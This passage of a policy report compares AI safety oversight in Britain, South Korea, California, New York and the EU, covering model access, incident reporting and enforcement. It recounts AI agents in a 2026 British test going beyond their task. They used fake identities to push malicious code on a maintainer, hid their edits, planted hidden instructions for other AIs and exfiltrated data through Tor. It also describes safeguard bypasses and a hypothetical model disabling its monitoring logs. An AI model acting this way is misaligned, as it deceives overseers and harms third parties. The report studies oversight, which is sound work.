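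This money pays for testing, but it does not entitle the institute to any models to test. Access depends on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Developers also let the institute test versions of their models that lack some of the usual safety filters, so that testers can see what the models can do. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model.

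The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

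Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He attributed the access to "trusted relationships". On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described this as a resumption after the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers. Since the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, the interruption was probably partial.

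Narayan was confident the institute would keep its access, but added that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute therefore needs the goodwill of the American government as well as the companies. One request from Washington disturbed agreements that the UK had spent almost three years building.

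### What developers and ministers did with its findings

The institute shares the weaknesses it finds with the companies. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (staff who attack a system to find its flaws), told the New York Times that developers "try to fix it, report something back to us". His team had recently taken about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that after British and American government testers found a general way around its safeguards, it restructured them instead of patching that one flaw.

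There is less public evidence for 2026 models. Anthropic did not say in June what the institute had found in Fable 5. Most of the known fixes also concern safeguards, which companies already want to strengthen because a broken safeguard embarrasses them and exposes customers to harm. Advising a company to hold back a profitable model would be a harder test of the institute's influence.

No such test is public, and there is no clear public case of a developer refusing a fix the institute asked for or a minister rejecting its advice. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that everyone complies, because the institute usually reports flaws to developers in private. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and the companies kept offering those models. A developer can fix the particular flaw that testers demonstrate and still accept the risk that others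 remain.

The institute's joint tests of Kimi K3 with the US center in July produced the closest thing to a finding that nobody had to act on. Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer, also had less reason than an American company to worry about its relations with the UK government.

The institute has a more direct route to influence inside the British government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the official authority on defending computer systems, and in his 2025 announcement Kyle directed it to build on the NCSC's expertise. In October 2026 Narayan asked both bodies to work with the culture department, which had taken over some of DSIT's digital work, on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents.

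Its leaders have also held posts close to the centre of government. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, in early 2026 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI when Sunak was Prime Minister.

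In November the institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a tipping point, and he asked the institute to publish its letter that afternoon. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

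The letter was not the only cause, as hackers had recently attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Even so, the Prime Minister had treated AI as a fairly minor issue in July, and by the end of November he had taken charge of it himself, citing his conversations with the institute as a reason.

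In his response, Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a duty to accept that help. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, which suggests that a testing body has more real authority over a minister than over a developer.

### The institute's own incident

On 28 July 2026, a week after Burnham announced the move, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff found that an AI agent had been trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

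The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a hacking task. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore went outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

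In the most serious incident, the agent attacked the open-source project. It researched the software's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

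According to the institute, no model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates an agent from the institute's other systems. This is accurate because the agents did not attack those systems and staff had deliberately given them internet access. But the sandbox protected only the institute, and nothing reliably prevented an agent with its safety filters off from reaching the public. From the maintainer's point of view, containment had failed.

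The institute puts much of the blame on its own choices. It had allowed open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task, although agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. The institute also had not told the agents to stay off public websites or avoid deceiving people. It has promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and a review of its past evaluations.

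The institute disclosed all this quickly. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported it on 5 August, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes a 35-page technical report. The institute also notified GitHub and helped remove what the agents left behind. No regulator appears to have ordered any of this, so a future director might choose to disclose less.

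### To whom the institute answers

The institute is part of a government department, so its director answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. In July 2026 that line of accountability was unusually hard to follow. Narayan had just become a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. On 22 July the Commons Business and Trade Committee wrote to the business secretary asking which policies, teams and budgets the enlarged department now held, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026).

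Parliamentary committees can ask officials for evidence, but the institute has been slow to respond. In July the same committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute took almost two months to reply, then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". Byrne's complaint was not about the incident, but it suggests that the institute felt little pressure from MPs in the weeks after it.

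The institute said it intended to have METR, the American non-profit, review the incident independently, and that the two were still settling the scope. METR has the expertise, but the organisation under review chooses its reviewer and helps set the terms, as at Anthropic. METR also relies on free access from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were involved in the incident.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but ministers have promised only to review whether it should cover government services too. Anyone the agents had injured could in principle have sued the government for negligence. None of these routes matches the powers that HSSIB, the safety investigator, has after a serious failure in an English hospital.

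### The argument over powers

Ministers' main argument against giving the institute powers is that AI should be regulated where people use it. A financial regulator already understands banks, and a health regulator understands hospitals, so each can judge whether a model is safe for its own sector. This approach avoids building a new regulator for a technology with thousands of uses, most of them harmless. It works less well for harm that occurs before anyone outside the company uses a model, because no bank or hospital regulator supervises testing at that stage. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. After its own incident, the institute warned that harm can come from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting".

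Supporters of the voluntary approach also point to the cooperation it has produced. In August, Narayan told Reuters that Britain's early access was "really, really unique" and that only the United States shared it, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. He was willing to consider compulsory testing before release if public safety required it. A company that faces legal penalties may well share less than it has to, and the institute's access to models without their filters would be hard to obtain by order alone. The September interruption weakens this argument, because good relations with the companies did not protect the institute when the companies' own government intervened.

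The voluntary model is also faster to set up. Ministers created the institute within months, while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, had not become law a year later. A testing body has to change its methods as models improve, and a detailed statute could make that harder. Parliament could avoid this by writing only the institute's powers and independence into law and leaving its methods to the scientists.

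Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that Britain has too little bargaining power to regulate foreign developers because it depends on American and Chinese models, which companies might release late or not at all if British rules became burdensome. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that, relative to the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The British figure predates any power to compel AI testing, so other causes must explain at least part of it. The higher EU figure is consistent with Smith's concern but cannot by itself show how much AI rules contributed.

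The US government could also use export controls to limit the effect of a British law. Under Lutnick's export letter in June, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to British officials. Without one, a British order to provide the models would have forced the company to disobey one of the two governments. Parliament could still ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but British users would then lose access because of an American decision.

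Supporters of a statute think the present arrangement gives companies too much control. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) records a petition to let the institute evaluate models before release and block dangerous ones. The petitioners also argued that a statute would protect the institute's "impartiality and longevity". The petition had little public support, with 15 signatures when the site recorded it.

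Better-known bodies have since made related demands. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. When Narayan promised stronger protections on 12 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in response that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

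Some parliamentarians want to go much further. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligent AI. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and this one has none. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to the cyber bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems as a last resort. The government rejected them, arguing that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

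Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October the government itself was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Later that month, soon after Polo's criticism, ministers proposed a clause of their own for the cyber bill. Smith writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model, because the developer would then be a critical supplier to an essential service. Regulation would thus still be based on where AI is used, but it would extend to the company that built the model.

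The bill was still before Parliament on 30 November, and Downing Street did not mention the clause in its summary that day. As Smith describes it, the clause would give these powers to the government as a whole. Ministers could use the institute's scientists to carry out the tests without giving the institute a statute of its own.

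## South Korea and California: named in law, enforced by others

South Korea and California, unlike Britain, each have a law in force that gives a particular office a role in AI safety, but another authority holds the power to punish. In South Korea the science ministry investigates and fines companies, and in California only the Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty.

### A Korean institute that the minister may run

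South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes industry by supporting data centres, training data and small firms. *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, 2025) describes it article by article in English. Under Article 12, the Minister of Science and ICT "may" establish an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks, and the government may fund it. Both powers are optional, so a minister who closed the institute or cut its budget would not obviously break the act.

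The institute is older than the act. The government set it up in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research organisation, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The act put the institute's functions into law but did not guarantee that there would be an institute to perform them. Summaries often make the provision sound stronger. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, lists the institute among the bodies that the act establishes. The ministry left the details of designating and running the institute to an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without the National Assembly's approval. The ministry opened a draft of the decree for comment in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology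 opened consultation*.

The institute has six functions under Article 12. It defines and analyses safety risks, does policy research, studies standards and methods for assessing safety, researches safety technology and its standardisation, cooperates with foreign bodies, and supports the safe operation of AI systems. These functions suit a research laboratory, and they do not include a right to demand a model, inspect a company or publish a finding over someone's objection.

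The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation, saw this as a flaw. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposed amending Article 12 so that the institute could test models already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the results. In exchange, ITIF wanted fewer paperwork duties on companies and an end to computing power as a trigger for regulation. The legislature amended the act two days before it took effect, but the official table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) still lists the institute under Article 12, investigations under Article 40 and fines under Article 43.

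### What the ministry can do

The science ministry holds the powers that the institute lacks. Under Article 32, a company whose AI system was trained with more than a set amount of computation must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The company submits the results to the ministry, not to the institute. Ministry officials called this a world first in legislation on frontier AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, although California's law had taken effect three weeks earlier.

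According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the ministry can inspect premises and compel a company to hand over data if it suspects the company has breached Article 32, the rules on labelling AI-generated content, or the stricter rules for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and energy. If it confirms a breach, it can order the company to stop and correct the breach. The ministry therefore has access power, response authority and enforcement power.

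The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,700). They apply to companies that disobey a corrective order, fail to tell users that they are dealing with high-impact or generative AI, or fail to appoint a local representative when the act requires one. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists refusing an inspection. Neither list includes violating the safety duties in Article 32, so a frontier developer that neglects them would probably be fined only if it also disobeyed an order to comply.

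The ministry has also said that it will not impose fines during the act's first year, until January 2027, to help companies prepare. APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys, described the grace period as still in place in June. Any corrective orders issued in that year would be more useful evidence than the absence of fines, because they would show how the ministry interprets Article 32.

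Suppose that in the spring of 2027 the institute finds that a large Korean model will help a novice make a nerve agent and that its developer has no plan for dealing with such a failure. Reporting is not among the institute's six functions, so it decides whether to tell the ministry. The ministry then decides whether the model exceeds the computing threshold. If the model does not exceed the threshold and is not in a high-impact use, the developer may have broken no duty, however dangerous the model is. If the model does exceed the threshold, the ministry decides whether to investigate and whether to order a correction. The ministry can fine the developer only if it disobeys the order, and the ministry decides whether to do so. Action on the finding can stop at any of these points, and nothing in the institute's functions or the ministry's enforcement powers requires either of them to explain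 why.

In practice the ministry would probably hear about such a finding, because it oversees the research organisation that houses the institute. Whether it acted would depend on how the minister weighed the act's competing duties to promote the AI industry and to regulate it.

In February 2025 another Korean regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible privacy breaches. The commission acted under an older law and needed neither the institute nor the AI act, which was still 11 months from taking effect.

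### What California developers must report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and complying with it.

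In *Trust but Verify*, a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, with companies designing their own safety practices and officials checking their claims.

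Incident reports are an important part of that evidence. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. The definition covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
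- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

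The developer must report the incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must warn an authority suited to the incident, such as the police, within 24 hours, but this warning need not go to OES. Large developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

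CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar, and the events of 2026 support that description. No deaths or injuries were reported when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 would therefore have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the harm came from a catastrophic risk or the model had also deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes. A state with a working reporting system could still learn about its most alarming incident from the news.

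### From the emergency office to the Attorney General

OES must set up a way to receive reports. It must review those from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. It runs the system through its cybersecurity center, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that the public can use too.

After reading a report, OES may send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which would include the Attorney General. It must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. OES has no power under SB 53 to inspect the developer, demand further documents or order it to do anything. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

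The table traces a hypothetical report. A large developer discovers that a model it uses internally has been switching off the logs staff use to monitor it and hiding this from them.

| Step | Who decides | What the law requires | How it can end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the event | The developer | Report within 15 days if it meets the definition | The company concludes that the deception did not raise catastrophic risk, and tells nobody |
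| Review the report | OES | Review it | OES files it and takes no further step |
| Pass it on | OES | Nothing; OES "may" send it to others | OES keeps it, with no duty to give reasons |
| Investigate | Attorney General | Nothing | The office puts its staff on other cases |
| Sue | Attorney General | Nothing | The office finds no violation, or does not think the case worth bringing |
| Set the penalty | A court | Match the severity, up to $1 million per violation | The judge rules publicly |

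No one has to account for the outcome in public until the last step. The developer hears nothing, and neither does the employee who may have found the problem.

SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to report incidents, fail to publish or send required documents, make false or misleading statements about their risks, or fail to comply with their own frameworks. It does not penalise them for having an incident, even a serious one. If the developer in the example reported on time and its framework contained no promise about monitoring logs, it would owe no penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

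California's $1 million maximum penalty is almost 50 times South Korea's. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, it equals about 17 hours of revenue, compared with roughly 22 minutes for the Korean maximum. Penalties for several violations could add up, but neither maximum would deter a company with billions in revenue. Such a company probably cares more about bad publicity and a court's findings.

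Under the law, a civil action for the penalty may be "brought only by the Attorney General". This excludes OES, as well as the local prosecutors and members of the public who can sue under some other Californian laws. The Legislature gave no reason in the text. Having a single enforcer makes developers less likely to face conflicting lawsuits over the same vague duty, an outcome companies would have wanted. But nobody else can bring the claim if the Attorney General declines.

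Lawmakers first planned to combine the two roles. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a mid-2025 version of the bill would have had the Attorney General both run the reporting system and enforce the bill, with the power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. In a later analysis, the committee describes the emergency office as receiving the reports. The power to update definitions was reduced to a yearly recommendation from a third agency, the Department of Technology.

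SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list OES as a recipient for these reports. An employee's warning and the company's report of the same event could therefore reach different offices, and neither office has a duty to compare them.

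### The case against OpenAI

OES has published nothing about the reports it has received. Its first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no summaries so far. The summary will combine and anonymise the incidents, so readers may learn how many there were but not which companies had them.

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been far more visible. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He asked anyone with information about similar incidents to contact his own office. OpenAI told reporters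 it looked forward to providing the information, and a spokesperson said the company had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A claim that a company misled people could rest on SB 53's ban on false statements or on older consumer-protection law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The court has not yet decided the case.

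The lawsuit is good evidence that an enforcer does not need to run the reporting system. Bonta had OpenAI's public disclosure, subpoena power and a political reason to act, and he went from subpoena to lawsuit in about six weeks. He did not mention any report to OES when he announced the subpoena. But if a company reported an incident only to OES, in confidence, there would be no such pressure at the start, and the Attorney General would learn of it only if OES chose to tell him or an employee did.

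### New York's office in the financial regulator

New York combines more of these functions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier-model law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

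The final RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The largest difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that licenses and supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules and that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The department already gives banks 72 hours to report cyberattacks. The version Hochul first signed also required the office to register developers and charge them fees to pay for oversight, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

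Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a New York office that will receive reports from developers and the public in much the same categories as California's. But according to the law firm Davis Polk, the New York office will also enforce some provisions against large developers, while the state's Attorney General enforces others.

If the developer with the tampered logs reported to New York in 2027, the office that read the report could also act on it. If the company had broken a provision the office enforces, its staff could begin enforcement without persuading another agency to act. They could refer other violations to the Attorney General. If the company had broken no rule but the incident revealed a gap, the office could write a new rule. California's emergency office cannot write such a rule, because its only rulemaking power under SB 53 is to accept compliance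 with an equivalent federal standard as compliance with California's.

In New York, the office could still decide that the report needs no action and not explain why, but legislators would know whom to ask. The office has no track record yet, and its parent department has far more experience examining banks than AI models.

### Should the office that hears also punish?

The usual argument for keeping accident investigators apart from regulators is that companies may be more candid with an office that cannot fine them. This has some force in California, where developers report incidents to emergency planners and the reports are exempt from public disclosure. But SB 53 gives candour limited protection, because OES may pass any incident report to the Attorney General, and the law does not stop him from using it as evidence that the company broke its own framework. A developer's lawyers will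 draft the "short and plain statement" that the law calls for knowing that he may read it. In South Korea the separation protects candour even less, since the minister who may run the institute also issues the fines.

SB 53 gives companies one solid reason to report incidents that doesn't depend on separating oversight from enforcement. A large developer can be penalised for hiding an incident but not merely for having one, so reporting is usually the safer choice.

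Separation also lets each office specialize. Emergency planners can warn hospitals or power companies without preparing a court case, and the Korean institute's researchers can spend their time on test methods instead of inspections. But an office that only receives reports may never acquire the expertise to understand them. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others treats the triage of incident reports as one of the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. OES has brought in some experts, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report.

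California's arrangement is fairer than South Korea's. In California the Attorney General has to prove a violation to a judge, who sets the penalty. South Korea separates scientific advice from enforcement, but the same ministry investigates suspected violations, issues orders and imposes fines. This may not matter much when fines are about $20,000, but an order to halt a product could cost a company far more.

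The main objection to separating oversight from enforcement is that no one is responsible for acting on reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report to OES will have. The problem is worse in California because the Governor appoints the head of OES, while voters elect the Attorney General separately. After a disaster, OES could truthfully say it had no power to act, and the Attorney General could truthfully say he had never seen the report.

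A modest change would deal with much of this while keeping the offices separate. The Legislature could require OES to send every developer's report to the Attorney General within a fixed time, or record its reasons for not doing so. It could also require the Attorney General to record what he decided. Neither office now has such a duty to respond. Companies would be less candid in their reports, though perhaps only a little, since they already know that OES can forward them.

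Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has proposed much larger changes. He ordered a review of the state's AI safety law on 18 September, after the hacking incidents, and published its recommendations two months later. Under the recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and widen incident reporting. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. Newsom has already signed separate bills creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

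These recommendations would give California the response authority that SB 53 lacks, if lawmakers adopt them and federal law does not override them. Newsom's summary assigns the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an office. If OES, which helped prepare the recommendations, held that power, developers would be sending their confidential reports to an agency that could shut down their models. Another office would need the reports quickly, and current law does not require OES to share them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably have to choose the office.

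## The European AI Office: a statute with powers to investigate and fine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can read incident reports about the most capable AI models, as California's emergency office can, but it can also punish developers. It can make a developer answer questions and hand over a model for testing, ask the company to withdraw the model, and fine it if it refuses. The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of this work. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months and had used only the power to ask questions.

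### A part of the Commission

The European Commission created the AI Office before the EU adopted the law the Office enforces, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect that February, and lawmakers adopted the Act in June. The decision put the Office inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and under that department's annual management plan. The Office drew its officials from elsewhere in the department and its operating money from an existing EU fund, the Digital Europe Programme.

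The decision gives the Office two kinds of task that can conflict. The Office investigates breaches of the rules on AI models, but must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help the EU's economy compete. South Korea's science ministry has a similar pair of duties. In enforcement, the Office has a supporting role, "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission".

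The AI Act then put this arrangement into statute. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Article 3 defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Under Article 88, only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to the Office but remains free to organise its own departments.

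The Commission could therefore probably move, split or rename the Office by a new decision, much as Burnham moved Britain's institute, but it could not drop the enforcement task, because the Act assigns that to the Commission itself. Only the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, can change the Act, and they normally need a proposal from the Commission to do so.

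These institutions can change a statute fairly fast when they agree. The Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Parliament voted for the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July. The amendments postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

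The Digital Omnibus amendments did not change the Office's powers over general-purpose models, but they widened its remit. It now also supervises most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

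### Why the Commission decides, and not an agency

The EU has dozens of separate agencies, and lawmakers could have created one for AI, though case law limits what such an agency may decide. The European Medicines Agency, for example, assesses new drugs, but the Commission formally authorises them.

The main limit comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, charged steelmakers a levy to even out the cost of scrap metal and had two bodies under Belgian private law run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court annulled the demand. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to weigh competing goals, because that would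 shift responsibility for policy to a body to which the treaties had not given it.

The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, in a case about short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A 2012 regulation let an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, restrict short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member state, cited *Meroni* and asked the Court to strike down this power. The Court refused because it found the conditions on the power precise enough for judges to review. The agency could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability with effects across borders, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures expired after three months unless it renewed them.

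An EU agency for AI could therefore probably have the power to suspend a model if the law set similarly tight conditions, such as a defined dangerous ability and a time limit. A general power to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable would be much harder to defend, because that judgement requires weighing safety against innovation and trade. The Commission can make such choices because the treaties give it responsibility for them.

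The Office has little independence from the commissioners. Articles 88 to 94, which cover enforcement against model developers, contain no rule like the one that stops the British health secretary from directing the outcome of an HSSIB investigation. The Act requires the Commission to review by August 2028 whether the Office has enough powers and resources. The Commission must also consider, in reports due in 2029 and 2031, whether the EU needs a separate agency.

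### From a question to a fine

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Every company that provides one in the EU must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, must also test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

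Enforcement usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask a provider for the documents it has to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer, and the provider must reply. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Office about that model's provider.

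If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the source code, the weights and access to the computers that run the model. The Commission can also ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have. Its testers can inspect and alter the model's state while they interact with it. The Commission can require a company to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did.

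No private or British tester has a right to anything like this. Even METR's employee-level arrangement at Anthropic excludes the model's architecture.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The company under evaluation can object to the choice. The independence rule is sensible, but many of the people who know frontier models best have worked with the companies that make them. It could be awkward, for example, to appoint METR to evaluate a Claude model.

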